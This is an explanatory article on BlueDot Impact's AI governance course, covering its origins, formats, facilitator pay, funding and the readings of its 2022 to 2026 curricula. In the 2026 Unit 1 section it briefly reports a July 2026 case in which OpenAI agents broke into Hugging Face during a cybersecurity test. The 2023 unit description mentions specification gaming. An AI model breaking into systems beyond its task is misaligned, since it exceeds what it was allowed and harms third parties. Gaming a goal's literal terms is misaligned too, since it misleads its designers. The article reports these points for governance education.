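# BlueDot Impact's AI Governance course: curriculum, cohorts and alumni

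## Where the course came from and how it runs

BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit headquartered in San Francisco, runs Frontier AI Governance, a free online course about the laws, policies and institutions that could steer the most capable AI systems. Participants read set texts, do exercises and then meet in small groups on video calls to debate the reading. In November 2026, the course page, *Frontier AI Governance*, was aimed at engineers, researchers and founders who wondered what their technical skills were worth in policy. It was also aimed at professionals from fields such as law, national security and journalism, and at people considering a career in AI governance who wanted to test their interest first. The course does not teach corporate compliance or a company's internal rules on AI use.

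### From a student group to BlueDot

The course grew out of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with their time and money. In 2021 EA Cambridge, the movement's student group at the University of Cambridge, started an online reading programme on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Dewi Erwan, now BlueDot's chief executive, ran the programme, and Richard Ngo, then a PhD student at Cambridge, chose the readings. Governance was a small part of the programme at first. In the summer 2021 round, the groups interested in policy replaced the last three weeks of technical material with a short list of governance readings.

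The organisers then announced a full governance track on the Effective Altruism Forum in November 2021, in *AI Governance Course*, and first ran it in early 2022. They argued that no existing introduction to the field could take large numbers of newcomers and also offer breadth, context and career information, and that it was hard to find one with even a few of these features.

The team behind the Cambridge courses founded BlueDot Impact in August 2022. The team had also run a course on alternative proteins. BlueDot Impact explained in its launch announcement that the split would let a separate organisation work only on the courses. The timeline in its *About us* dates the organisation's move into AI governance to 2023, which doesn't count the Cambridge round held in early 2022, before BlueDot existed.

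In June 2023, BlueDot Impact invited applications for a governance round that would run from July to September, and said it had renamed its website from AGI Safety Fundamentals to AI Safety Fundamentals. It later merged its separate sites into bluedot.org because maintaining several split its engineers' time and many people were taking both AI and biosecurity courses. By March 2026, the old governance address led to a page headed "Frontier AI Governance". A cached copy of that page survives in Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety Fundamentals Governance Track*.

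### Taking the course in late 2026

People must apply to join the course, and BlueDot Impact said in a 2026 post that it rejects about 75% of applicants. It added that most of those it rejects are not bad candidates but have applied to the wrong course. The first confusion it describes is with corporate AI governance. BlueDot wants people whose main question is how to govern systems that might be smarter than humans within a few years.

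In an older post, BlueDot Impact reviewed the governance round before mid-2024 and found that four mistakes accounted for 92% of rejections. Applicants were too vague about how the course would lead to useful work (37%), misunderstood the subject (32%), had plans that were too complicated (17%), or stated goals that contradicted each other (6%). These figures cover only rejected applicants, so they don't give an acceptance rate. They suggest that the form tests an applicant's plans at least as much as their knowledge.

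As late as July 2026, BlueDot Impact recommended that applicants first take its AGI Strategy course, a 25-hour introduction to the incentives and risks of AI development. On the November page, it requires no earlier course or technical qualification and says only that some familiarity with AI capabilities and risks will help. Many participants probably still take AGI Strategy first, since BlueDot Impact still says on its homepage that most people start with that course and then specialise.

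Participants choose between taking the course over six consecutive days and taking it part-time over six weeks. Applicants enter the hours when they are free, and BlueDot, which runs many groups across time zones, tries to place them in one that fits. In 2023 it also grouped people by policy expertise, but the current page mentions only availability.

In each of the course's six units, participants spend four to five hours on readings and exercises, then join a two-hour live discussion led by a Teaching Fellow, BlueDot's current name for a facilitator. The last unit, which the course hub lists as *Finding Your Leverage Point*, focuses on each participant's own next step, and the certificate comes at the end of it.

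Graduates join an alumni community that shares job and fellowship openings, and they can apply for two types of grant. Rapid Grants provide up to $20,000 for a project, an event or testing an idea. Career Transition Grants provide $20,000 to $200,000 so that someone can leave a job to move into the field. Taking the course doesn't guarantee a grant, and the course doesn't include a research placement like those full-time fellowships offer.

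Applicants who are not accepted can still use the materials. Under rules BlueDot Impact published in 2026, anyone may run an independent version with the same readings and discussion documents, provided they credit BlueDot and do not present the course as BlueDot's own. Local organisers can also propose an official group, but every member must pass the standard application review, and the group does not go ahead if too few do. Members of official groups get a certificate, access to BlueDot's Slack workspace and career support.

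### Formats and hours

BlueDot and its predecessor have offered the course in at least five formats. For the two long versions below, the total hours are the weekly hours multiplied by the number of weeks. The other totals come from the organisers.

| Version | Length | Load | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2022 | 11 weeks, with a capstone project | 2–4 hours a week | 22–44 hours |
| 2023 to early 2025 | 12 weeks: 8 taught, 4 for a project | about 5 hours a week | about 60 hours |
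| Fast-Track, early 2025 | 5 days | 3.5 hours a day | about 15 hours |
| Version listed in July 2026 | 5 days or 5 weeks | about 5 hours a day or week | 25 hours |
| Late 2026 | 6 days or 6 weeks | 6–7 hours a day or week | about 40 hours |

The 12-week course required the most work in total. According to AI Safety Fundamentals' *AI Governance Course*, participants spent the first eight weeks doing two to three hours of reading and attending a two-hour discussion each week, in groups of about six. They then had four weeks to produce their own project, with weekly feedback from others working on similar projects. BlueDot reported that the best projects had put people in touch with policy teams in national governments.

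The Fast-Track was for people who could not wait for the next long round or spare three months. It ran six times in January and February 2025, and applicants heard back by the Friday before a Monday start. It was advertised as 15 hours, but the daily schedule in AI Safety Fundamentals' *AI Governance Fast-Track*, with two hours of study and an hour and a half of discussion, adds up to 17.5 hours over the week. Participants needed more background than those on the long course, and had to have completed an introductory course on transformative AI or know the equivalent.

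According to a 2025 BlueDot Impact job advert, Luke Drago, a former participant who joined the staff, then redesigned the curriculum and cut delivery from 12 weeks to five. The late 2026 course reverses part of that cut. It provides 40 hours of teaching over half the time or less, roughly matching the 12-week version, which had eight taught weeks of four to five hours each (32 to 40 hours). The four-week project has not returned. BlueDot now suggests doing a project after the course, which leaves graduates to find their own feedback and deadlines.

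### Facilitators

BlueDot insists that facilitators run discussions rather than lecture. In the 12-week course, they received a step-by-step guide for each session, which they could adapt to their group. AI Safety Fundamentals' *Why facilitate?* asked that facilitators know the curriculum, speak fluent English and have worked in a relevant area such as machine learning research or public policy.

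The requirements for facilitators have since become stricter. The newest terms available, in an April 2026 copy of BlueDot Impact's *Facilitator*, require knowledge well beyond the curriculum and exclude people with no direct experience in AI safety or governance. Facilitators should also mentor participants one to one, identify the strongest and help them move quickly into openings elsewhere, so the weekly discussion is partly a chance for ambitious participants to show their ability. BlueDot pays for mentoring and similar work at the same rate as for a session.

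In 2024 BlueDot began hiring a few Teaching Fellows on contract to lead five to ten groups each and help revise the curriculum, working 15 to 30 hours a week for 16 weeks. Ordinary facilitators took one or two groups. The current course page uses "Teaching Fellow" more broadly. BlueDot Impact's *AI Governance Teaching Fellow* justified the new role on the grounds that, in BlueDot's experience, people who led several groups tended to run better sessions and give more useful comments on the readings.

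Candidates for that role went through a short form, a 40-minute interview and reference checks. Another advert, BlueDot Impact's *Teaching Fellow, AI Governance*, describes the interview as a practice session in which the interviewers play the participants. BlueDot accepts applications for the role in the 2026 advert on a rolling basis, and that advert lists no selection steps.

Facilitators for the 12-week course trained for two weeks before it started. Each week included two hours of study and a two-hour discussion hosted by BlueDot staff. The training covered how to lead a group, and BlueDot assessed facilitators' knowledge of AI safety during recruitment. BlueDot still had a *Facilitator Training* course in 2026 and lets outside groups use the materials.

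Facilitator pay has changed with the format. EA Cambridge offered facilitators $1,000 for the early 2022 round. Facilitators on the 12-week course earned £1,180 for one group, which BlueDot estimated at £27 to £40 an hour depending on preparation. The 2024 Teaching Fellows earned between £4,900 and £9,600 a round. An April 2026 advert offers $250 a session, or $50 an hour for three hours of preparation and two of discussion, and $150 a session for each further group. It gives session counts for BlueDot's other courses but not for the governance course. If the same rate applies to that course's six units, a facilitator would earn $1,500 for one group.

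### Attendance and completion

At the start of 2023, BlueDot Impact did not track attendance and did not know whether participants were doing the reading, according to its own review of that year. By December it had built a video-call system that recorded who came and a tool that let participants switch groups themselves.

Under BlueDot Impact's *Policies*, written for the AI Safety Fundamentals courses, participants are expected to do the required reading and attend every discussion. Anyone who can't make a session should join another group that week, or catch up with the facilitator if they miss the week entirely. BlueDot can give a written warning to participants who don't comply and, very rarely, remove them, but it makes allowances for illness and emergencies.

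Certificate requirements have varied by format. The Fast-Track gave a certificate only to people who attended all five discussions and finished the required study. The 12-week course gave one for the taught phase and another for a submitted project. In its 2026 rules for local groups, BlueDot promises a certificate "upon completion" but doesn't specify how many sessions that requires.

BlueDot does not appear to have published attendance or completion rates for any governance round, although it has had the means to measure attendance since 2023. The closest available figures are from its course on AI alignment, the technical problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. Jones (2024) reported in *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* that 67% of participants attended the eighth session, down from 71% in the March round, and that 50% completed a project, up from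 36%. The 2024 governance course also had a long taught phase and a project, so its drop-off may well have been similar. The alignment figures are a poor guide to the current six-day governance course, which gives people much less time to drop out but requires far more work each day.

### Who pays

Participants pay only if they choose to. During the AI Safety Fundamentals period, BlueDot said it was funded entirely by philanthropy, put the cost at roughly £600 per participant, and invited voluntary payments at the end. It gave the same figure for the 12-week course and the five-day Fast-Track, so the figure is probably a rough average rather than the cost of either.

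BlueDot's largest donor on public record is Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until recently. Its support goes back to June 2022, before BlueDot's founding. In July 2023 it recommended £300,000 (about $389,000) for general support, and in August 2024 it recommended a further £3,867,018 (about $5 million) over two years. Good Ventures, the foundation that funds much of Coefficient Giving's grantmaking, lists a 2025 grant of $25,649,888 over three years. All three grants went to BlueDot as a whole, with no sum set aside for the governance course.

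Together they come to about $31 million. By November 2026 BlueDot put its total funding at $71 million, but did not name the donors on its "About us" page. It had 20 staff, mostly in San Francisco and London, and planned to reach 50 within a year. It had also awarded $12.6 million in grants across all its programmes.

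## What the course taught from 2022 to 2025

Three main curricula preceded the 2026 course. The first, taught in early 2022, was a general introduction to AI governance. In 2023 BlueDot replaced it with a sequence built largely around one strategy, in which countries that regulate AI use their control of advanced chips to hold back or win over those that don't. The version for 2024 and 2025 covered a wider range of policies and had a separate unit on existing law.

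BlueDot keeps the reading lists for the two later versions on its website but has edited some of them since the courses ran. The dates of the copies cited below therefore matter, and any lists that participants made at the time are a better guide to what was taught.

### 2022: an introduction to the problem

The organisers released the first governance curriculum on 29 November 2021, according to an edit to *AGI Safety Fundamentals curriculum and application* (2021), the announcement of the parallel course on technical alignment. Most of the details in the governance course's own announcement, including the abbreviated curriculum, were later deleted as outdated.

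The Centre for Effective Altruism described the governance curriculum as a quick way to learn the foundations for research or policy work on transformative AI, meaning AI that could change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did. *What are some helpful AI policy resources?*, a page of links for newcomers, lists the course's topics as the case for starting on governance early, the large-scale dangers of AI, the main actors shaping its development, and the strategic questions and policy tools that could affect their choices. If the weeks followed that order, participants spent much of the course on the problem and the main actors before reaching policy.

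Some texts that the organisers wrote in 2022 stayed on the 2023 reading list, and are probably the best remaining sample of the first curriculum. *Avoiding Extreme Global Vulnerability as a Core AI Governance Problem*, by AI Safety Fundamentals, argued that some organisations may deploy harmful AI systems without intending harm. An organisation could misjudge a dangerous system as safe, because the consequences of deployment are hard to assess. Competition could also push developers to cut corners. If the first to deploy takes all the gains, its rivals have little to lose by rushing. By this argument, good behaviour by most developers isn't enough, and the 2023 curriculum was largely about how to constrain the rest.

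### 2023: the risks

BlueDot developed the 2023 version with advice from people in the field, including Ben Garfinkel, Haydn Belfield and Claire Boine. It had eight taught units and a ninth for projects. One participant's reading list from the summer round, *AI Governance (Q3 2023 Cohort)* (2023), lists the same eight topics as BlueDot's archived course page.

The first unit covered machine learning. Its readings included a 2020 paper by Ben Buchanan on the "AI triad", the algorithms, data and computing power that modern AI needs. *AGI Safety Fundamentals* (2023), another participant's notes on the week, begins with the same paper. The triad prepared participants for later units, where BlueDot argued that computing power was the easiest of the three to regulate.

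In the second unit, on catastrophic risks, participants read Victoria Krakovna and colleagues on "specification gaming", where an AI system meets the literal terms of its goal without doing what its designers wanted. The third unit, on why safety is hard, included Holden Karnofsky's *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Nobody's on the Ball on AGI Alignment* and the 2022 text on global vulnerability.

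### 2023: from safety rules to treaties

The next three units covered a single policy problem. BlueDot Impact's *AI Governance (2023)* sets out the reasoning. Standards and regulations could reduce the risks from frontier AI, but some states might not adopt them. A "cautious coalition" of countries could try to stay ahead of those states and use its lead to reduce risks, or it could bring more countries in through treaties. Archived copies of BlueDot Impact's *Unit 4*, *Unit 5* and *Unit 6*, from January, March and May 2026 respectively, list the same core readings as the participant's list from 2023.

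Unit 4 covered rules for developers. In a primer for the unit, BlueDot Impact (2023) distinguished standards, which are formal descriptions of best practice and are not binding by themselves, from regulations, which governments impose. It suggested aiming both at "industrial-scale" development, in which companies were spending over $100 million to make models like GPT-4. More computing power tends to produce more capable models, so the largest projects carry especially severe risks. Only wealthy organisations can afford these projects, so narrow rules could spare small startups and most academics. Regulators would also do better acting before training ends, because a finished model is easy to copy and might be stolen.

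The primer covers five kinds of safety practice:

- testing models for dangerous abilities, and restricting further training or release according to the results
- assessing training plans before work starts
- protecting models and trade secrets from theft
- releasing models in stages through an interface that the developer can monitor
- training models to refuse catastrophic misuse and to act in line with human interests

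BlueDot judged that none of these was technically mature in August 2023. It also warned that industry could capture its regulators, and that agencies might lack money and staff. Making companies liable for damage would give them a reason to be careful, but a company can pay only after the harm, and only as much as it has. BlueDot left for later weeks the questions of how to enforce rules internationally and how regulation might affect a country's ability to compete.

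Unit 5 covered non-proliferation, the first response to those problems. In *Primer on AI Chips and AI Governance*, BlueDot Impact argued that governments struggle to control data and algorithms because anyone can copy them, whereas chips are physical and can be tracked. As of 2023, Nvidia and Google designed the chips for all frontier models, only the Dutch company ASML made the most advanced lithography machines, and only Taiwan's TSMC could reliably manufacture the most advanced chips. A few governments could therefore require others to meet safety standards before importing chips. The United States restricted chip exports to China in 2022, and the Netherlands and Japan later imposed related controls.

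The unit also covered talent through Remco Zwetsloot's *Winning the Tech Talent Competition*, because BlueDot saw immigration policy as one way for a coalition to keep its lead.

BlueDot concluded that chip controls could only delay the spread of dangerous models, and it was unsure whether the delay would give researchers enough time for safety work. It cited estimates by the research group Epoch AI that the computing power needed for a given accuracy in image recognition had fallen by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2015, while the number of operations a dollar could buy had doubled about every 2.5 years. If both trends held for frontier models, a $100 million training run would cost about $260,000 five years later. Wealthy states could also use larger numbers of older chips instead.

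The case for Unit 6, on international agreements, is stronger if wealthy states can't be shut out. Chips were central to this unit too. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* proposed monitoring computing power to check whether states and companies were following rules on large training runs. Garfinkel's survey of cryptographic technologies was relevant to how inspectors might verify compliance without learning a developer's secrets. The second and third steps are less independent than they look, because export controls and this kind of inspection both stop working if developers can train dangerous models on a few ordinary chips.

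Participants also read excerpts on earlier attempts at arms control, collected in BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*. Some of the history is encouraging. In 1960 John F. Kennedy worried that as many as 20 countries could have a nuclear capability by 1964, yet only nine had nuclear weapons in 2023. But one excerpt lists reasons why AI may be harder to control: private companies lead its development, nuclear tests are easier to detect, and extra nuclear weapons add little strategic value once a state can reliably retaliate.

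Another excerpt, from Paul Scharre's *Army of None*, raises a problem for the proposals in this unit. Scharre found that complete bans on a weapon tend to succeed more often than complicated rules about its use. He drew on Thomas Schelling's argument that the strongest limits are simple and "not a matter of degree", like the rule against any use of poison gas. A cap on the computing power used in a training run is a matter of degree, so by Schelling's reasoning it should be harder to maintain than a ban. It might do better if monitors can measure computing power precisely.

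### 2023: other proposals and careers

Unit 7 covered the alternatives in 58 minutes of core reading, compared with about five hours across Units 4 to 6, according to the times in BlueDot Impact's *AI Governance (2023)*. BlueDot Impact's *Unit 7* includes OpenAI's charter, Luke Muehlhauser's *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy* and Katja Grace's *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI*. BlueDot's stated purpose was to let participants "know what others are discussing".

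BlueDot told participants in the 2023 course that there was much uncertainty and debate, and its primers contain some of the best objections to chip controls. But the course required little reading that would help participants compare those controls with a slowdown or with a "CERN for AI" (a joint international laboratory).

Unit 8 covered careers in strategy research, technical work and policy, with separate guides for the US, Europe and China. A later edit to BlueDot Impact's *Unit 8* replaced the guide to US policy careers on the participant's list with *Emerging Tech Policy Careers*. Participants then chose a project track, such as field-building, which began with readings on how public health and other fields had grown.

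### 2024–25: a wider set of policies

BlueDot had begun to broaden the readings by July 2024. Its course podcast, *AI Safety Fundamentals*, by then included recordings of the OECD's AI principles, UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and the Bletchley Declaration, which governments signed at the UK's 2023 AI safety summit. None of these was a core reading in the summer 2023 round.

BlueDot Impact's *AI Governance (2024-2025)* lists eight units. Their core readings are below, with the date of each copy in brackets.

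- *Unit 1*, How AI Systems Work (December 2025): introductions to machine learning and large language models, and Buchanan's paper on the AI triad.
- *Unit 2*, The Promise and Perils of AI (November 2025): texts on risk and alignment beside the optimistic *Machines of Loving Grace* and the sceptical *Why Transformative Artificial Intelligence Is Really, Really Hard to Achieve*.
- *Unit 3*, Foundations of AI Governance (January 2026): two general introductions to the field, and the AI triad again.
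- *Unit 4*, The AI Policy Toolkit (July 2026): a general handbook for technology policy, a paper on regulating frontier AI, two texts on resilience, and the historical case studies from 2023.
- *Unit 5*, How AI is Governed Today (September 2026): surveys of AI law around the world, and a report on the California governor's veto of an AI safety bill.
- *Unit 6*, Governance at Frontier AI Companies (October 2025): corporate structures, and "responsible scaling policies", in which companies promise stronger safeguards as their models become more capable.
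- *Unit 7*, Proposals to Govern AI (November 2025): eight readings, including *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, *A Narrow Path* and *Keep The Future Human*.
- *Unit 8*, Contributing to AI Governance (August 2026): career advice, project ideas and *Become a Person Who Actually Does Things*.

Participants first learned what governments and companies were already doing, then judged proposals for change. This order makes it easier to consider what a proposal would add.

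The table compares the versions by their unit titles. The policy units include "Foundations of AI Governance", and the counts leave out one of the eight units in each version, the one on how AI works.

| Version | Units | Main question | Risks | Policy tools | Careers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2022 | 8 weeks of reading | Why does AI governance matter, and who can influence AI? | Titles unavailable | Titles unavailable | Titles unavailable |
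| 2023 | 8, plus projects | How can cautious countries limit dangerous AI at home and abroad? | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| 2024–25 | 8 | How do governments and companies govern AI, and what else could they do? | 1 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 1 of 8 |

By this count only one unit moved from risks to policy, but the reading lists changed far more. Of the 41 core readings on the participant's 2023 list, only four are still core in the 2024–25 archive, and another five are optional. Nine of the 13 core readings in Units 4 to 6 of the 2023 course no longer appear at all, including Shavit's paper and BlueDot's chip primer. The standards primer is now optional. Among the eight proposals in Unit 7, compute governance has one core reading, *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, whose structure BlueDot had partly borrowed for its chip primer.

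Existing law and company practice had no units in 2023 but now have nearly five hours of core reading between them. The two texts on resilience add a different approach, preparing society to withstand and recover from the harm dangerous systems cause, whereas chip controls are meant to stop those systems from spreading. In the notes for its podcast *AI Safety Fundamentals*, BlueDot described resilience as an under-discussed way to reduce AI risk.

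So the course moved from building a case for one family of policies towards surveying many, but it broadened its view of the problem much less. Several of the proposals in Unit 7 are about superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. Texts devoted to present-day harms, such as articles on wrongful arrests and on Israel's use of AI to select bombing targets, are only optional reading in Unit 2.

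### The April 2025 update and the shorter course

BlueDot revised the course in April 2025 but did not describe the changes on the course page. The 5 April copy of BlueDot Impact's *Governance Course* has no update notice, while the May copy gives April as the date of the last update. Both copies have the same introduction, most of which BlueDot had already used for the 2023 course.

The surviving reading lists probably show the course after this update. They include *Keep The Future Human*, which Anthony Aguirre published in March 2025. They also differ from what BlueDot taught earlier. For example, BlueDot called a report on AI and the life sciences a core resource when recording it for the podcast, but the report was optional by July 2026. BlueDot has labelled the same eight units both "2024-2025" and *AI Governance (2024)*.

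BlueDot's archive also has a shorter variant, probably for one of the five-session formats. In *Unit 2*, on the policy toolkit, BlueDot kept the policy handbook and both resilience texts but dropped the paper on frontier regulation and the historical case studies. In *Unit 4*, it kept four of the six core readings on companies.

BlueDot Impact's *Unit 5* reduces the eight proposals to three: compute governance; "if-then commitments", which are promises to adopt particular safeguards if a model shows a dangerous ability; and "defensive acceleration", which means speeding up technologies that protect people from AI risks. The reading on international institutions is gone, although agreements between states had a whole unit in 2023.

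## The 2026 curriculum and the dispute over its framing

In 2026 BlueDot made international agreements central to the course again, after leaving them out of the shorter version. Participants consider whether governments should slow or stop work on superintelligence, then test their answer against a scenario in which AI has begun to speed up its own development. AI Safety Montréal, an independent group, published the fullest public outline of the six units, *Frontier AI Governance course*, for its own round in November and December 2026. The group follows the curriculum as BlueDot updated it in September. BlueDot's unit pages add instructions and some of the course author's comments on the readings.

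### Units 1 and 2: evidence and power

Unit 1 is about how to judge evidence on frontier AI. Participants read OpenAI's "system card" for its GPT-6 Astra model, in which the company reports its own tests of the model's abilities and risks. They compare it with outside work, including measurements by the independent evaluation group METR of how long a task AI agents can complete. Ajeya Cotra's essay on "takeoff speeds" is about how quickly AI might move from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Helen Toner's *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* covers the complication that a model can be excellent at one task and poor at another that looks no harder.

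The unit's case study is a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while taking a cybersecurity test. Participants write a short briefing for a decision-maker. In the discussion, they act as members of a fictional oversight board with government-backed powers.

No such board exists, so in Unit 2 participants look at who could act in practice. In the first reading in BlueDot Impact's *Power, Windows, and Dependencies*, Arnold and Llerena return to the Hugging Face break-in. They examined whether any existing law required anyone to report it and concluded that the answer was "unclear". BlueDot then distinguishes legal authority from the staff, access and technical skill needed to use it. It expects most institutions to have one without the other, and tells participants to look for policy openings in that gap.

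The other core readings cover companies, the US Congress, China and the UK. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares company documents like the responsible scaling policies in the 2024–25 course. BlueDot assigns the parts on dangerous capability thresholds and the conditions for halting development. Anton Leicht's essay sets out when Congress might pass AI laws through the end of 2027, and Matt Sheehan and Scott Singer explain how China governs AI more through standards and evaluations than through statute. Participants finish by drawing a map of the actors and what each depends on.

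### Unit 3: competing strategies

Unit 3 covers which overall strategy governments should follow. It starts with *Radical Optionality*, by Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock, which BlueDot Impact's *Visions of Victory* describes as a strategy for acting "when you don't know which world you're in". Participants then compare it with nine strategic visions in a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). The report places each vision on two scales, from private to government control and from centralised to distributed power, and rates it for feasibility and for the risks of AI takeover, war and concentrated power. A further reading, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examines who would oversee five US proposals, who would take part and whether the mechanism would work.

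After this survey, participants compare in detail two plans from the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that wrote the *AI 2027* scenario. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported the release of one of them, Plan A, on 9 July 2026. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents Plan A as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In its scenario, decisive action by the US and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as an arms control deal in which the two countries jointly regulate frontier development, so that neither has to fear that the other will cut corners and race ahead.

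Under the deal, according to the Effective Altruism Forum summary *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, each country would regulate its own companies and every party could check what the others were doing. The summary describes checking as feasible because about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI sits in large data centres that governments could declare to each other. The first inspection hardware would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. The parties would also prepare for the deal to collapse. They could give each other kill switches for new computing power, or build data centres in third countries, where a rival could destroy them without starting a world war.

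Under Plan S, governments would stop frontier development altogether. The AI Futures Project is sympathetic to this option but prefers Plan A, so participants in BlueDot Impact's *Face off* also read the case made by people who want a shutdown. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues drafted a treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) that would halt dangerous advances in capability until development can proceed without catastrophic risks. People could keep using current, safe AI applications in the meantime.

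For each plan, participants trace the route from intervention to good outcome, then identify its hardest dependency and most serious failure. They may reject both plans if they name a shared premise and explain what follows from rejecting it. For the unit's written task, in BlueDot Impact's *Argue it out (with yourself)*, participants make the best case for a view they disagree with.

### Unit 4: a plan under acceleration

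In Unit 4, participants ask what would happen to their preferred strategy if AI substantially sped up AI research. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, provides the scenario. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* offers competing models of how far automation could go, and OpenAI's account of its own research supplies some evidence. BlueDot Impact's *Grappling with the Intelligence Explosion*, written by the course author, warns that more code, experiments and agents don't automatically bring proportionately faster progress, because people and computing power may still be bottlenecks.

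Two other readings challenge the plans more directly. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang assume that states will race and propose deterrence instead of a treaty. If one state tried to dominate through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, using anything from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. Michael Nielsen's *ASI existential risk* questions whether controlling AI is the right aim. He argues that the basic danger is the power that a deep understanding of the world gives to whoever has it, and that regulators can't contain knowledge once it exists.

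In BlueDot Impact's *Exercise* for the unit, participants assume an intelligence explosion has begun. They look for the first point at which their plan fails, redesign it, and write a one-page brief on what the plan needs to become and what that would cost.

A participant who prefers Plan A could identify the roughly 1% of computing power outside the large data centres as a possible first point of failure. Inspectors can ignore it only while it is too little to build anything dangerous. If better algorithms made every chip ten times as productive, that 1% could do as much as 10% of the total did before. According to the forum summary, a covert project on smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with the open ones. That is reassuring about losing a race, but much less so about a system that is dangerous however far ahead the open projects are.

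The participant might respond by requiring smaller data centres to be open to inspection, with a threshold that falls automatically as algorithms improve. This would give the inspectors far more reach, and BlueDot asks who would oversee them. It uses Richard Ngo's essay *Distributed vs centralized agents* to explain the trade-off between the greater efficiency of centralised agents and the greater robustness of distributed ones. The course author describes the application to governance as "mine, not his".

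Plan S would give inspectors a simpler rule to enforce, which is an advantage according to the 2023 readings' reasoning about weapons bans. Its weakness is that a modest secret project becomes more valuable to the state running it the longer everyone else pauses. If the moratorium began after the explosion had started, governments would also have to decide whether existing models that can already do useful AI research still count as safe applications.

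### Unit 5: taking a position

Each group picks one of two debates for Unit 5. In BlueDot Impact's *When, if ever, should frontier development be slowed*, participants write roughly one page on what they would restrict, who would decide and on what evidence, and what would allow development to restart. They can also defend continuing development as it is now.

The Plan A supporter might restrict very large training runs and heavily automated AI research. Each government would decide for its own companies, based on independent tests, and the other government's inspectors could object. Development would resume when both governments accepted that a developer had met an agreed safety standard. The Plan S supporter would probably find it hardest to specify when development could resume, because a treaty that lasts until catastrophic risks are gone needs someone to judge when that has happened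 and a test for deciding it.

BlueDot provides readings that participants can use to test either answer. In one statement, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies ask the US government to back an international effort to build tools for pacing development. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a conditional promise by a single company. An essay by Joe Carlsmith distinguishes restraint by individual companies from collective restraint. Participants also check what their mechanism would have stopped at OpenAI, what would have moved elsewhere, and how anyone would know.

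Participants must then answer the best objection from Nick Bostrom or Nora Belrose. Belrose argues outright against a pause in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, while Bostrom considers the timing of superintelligence from the standpoint of people already alive. BlueDot asks whether the participants' mechanism would delay important benefits, obstruct safety research, concentrate power or create an "overhang", a build-up of unused computing power that could cause a sudden jump in AI capabilities when the restriction ends.

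The other debate is about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. BlueDot Impact's *How should we handle open weights as models get more capable?* treats the question of whether to have open models as settled, because many good ones already exist. In one core reading, Nathan Lambert puts them consistently six to nine months behind the best closed models. Another reading covers training spread across many locations, which makes it harder to govern AI by controlling large data centres. Participants write a page on where they stand and what would change their minds, and check that their position fits the strategic vision they chose in Unit 3. Supporters of Plan A could find this difficult, since inspectors in data centres can do little about a capable model that people have already downloaded.

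### Unit 6: the participant's next step

In the last unit, BlueDot Impact moves from what the world should do to what each participant should do. Participants write down their overall view, then the two or three uncertainties that would most change it if resolved. They list three to five things that need doing, check whether anyone is doing them well, and compare them with their own skills, contacts, location and finances. To discourage hedging, BlueDot has them choose the one thing they would work on for the next six months and say how they would spend a $1 million grant that arrived tomorrow.

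The result is one action for the next 30 days and a six-month plan, which the rest of the group tries to argue against. This addresses a weakness described in *Bridging the gap on AI safety policy*, in which a facilitator of several BlueDot groups called "what next?" the number one challenge for participants, including very experienced ones, and said that people had few ways to test their fit for policy work. A written plan gives participants something to start on but doesn't create more openings.

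### How BlueDot revises the list

BlueDot does not keep a public record of why it changes the readings. Comparing the current versions of its *Power, Windows, and Dependencies*, *Visions of Victory* and *Reframing the debate* with copies from 10 March 2026 shows how much it has changed since then.

| Reading | March 2026 | After the September 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Miles Brundage, *We're in Triage Mode for AI Policy* | Core | Optional |
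| Arnold and Llerena on reporting the Hugging Face incident | Not listed | Core |
| Michael Nielsen, *Which Future?* | Core | Optional |
| Michael Nielsen, *ASI existential risk* | Optional | Core |
| Winter and Bullock, *Radical Optionality* | Not listed | Core |
| Short introduction to the IAPS strategic visions | Core | Optional |

BlueDot replaced one of the six core readings in Unit 2. In the reading it removed, Brundage argued that governments had missed their chance to make good AI policy in 2025 and could now only do triage. Participants now start from a specific incident and the laws that might have applied to it, which gives them something more concrete to map.

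The unit became more critical of its own premises when Nielsen's *ASI existential risk* replaced his *Which Future?* as the core text. *Which Future?* treats alignment as a matter of institutions and ideas that reliably supply safety. *ASI existential risk* raises the harder question of whether any attempt to control who does what with AI can work. In comments on the newer core text, the course author concedes that most of the readings fall within a "contained AI governance paradigm" that treats this kind of control as the task.

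An August outline of Unit 5 had three questions marked as work in progress, including how much direct control governments should have over AGI. AI Safety Montréal's outline of the September version does not include them and has only the two finished debates.

### Present harms and future risks

Critics have written a great deal about the priorities of the course's field, but very little about the course itself. One example of the wider criticism is Müller and Spielkamp's *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a 2025 position paper from AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that works on the social effects of automated systems. The paper argues that talk of superintelligence draws attention and money away from harms that people can already document. It doesn't mention BlueDot, but it does criticise MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the first core reading in Unit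 4.

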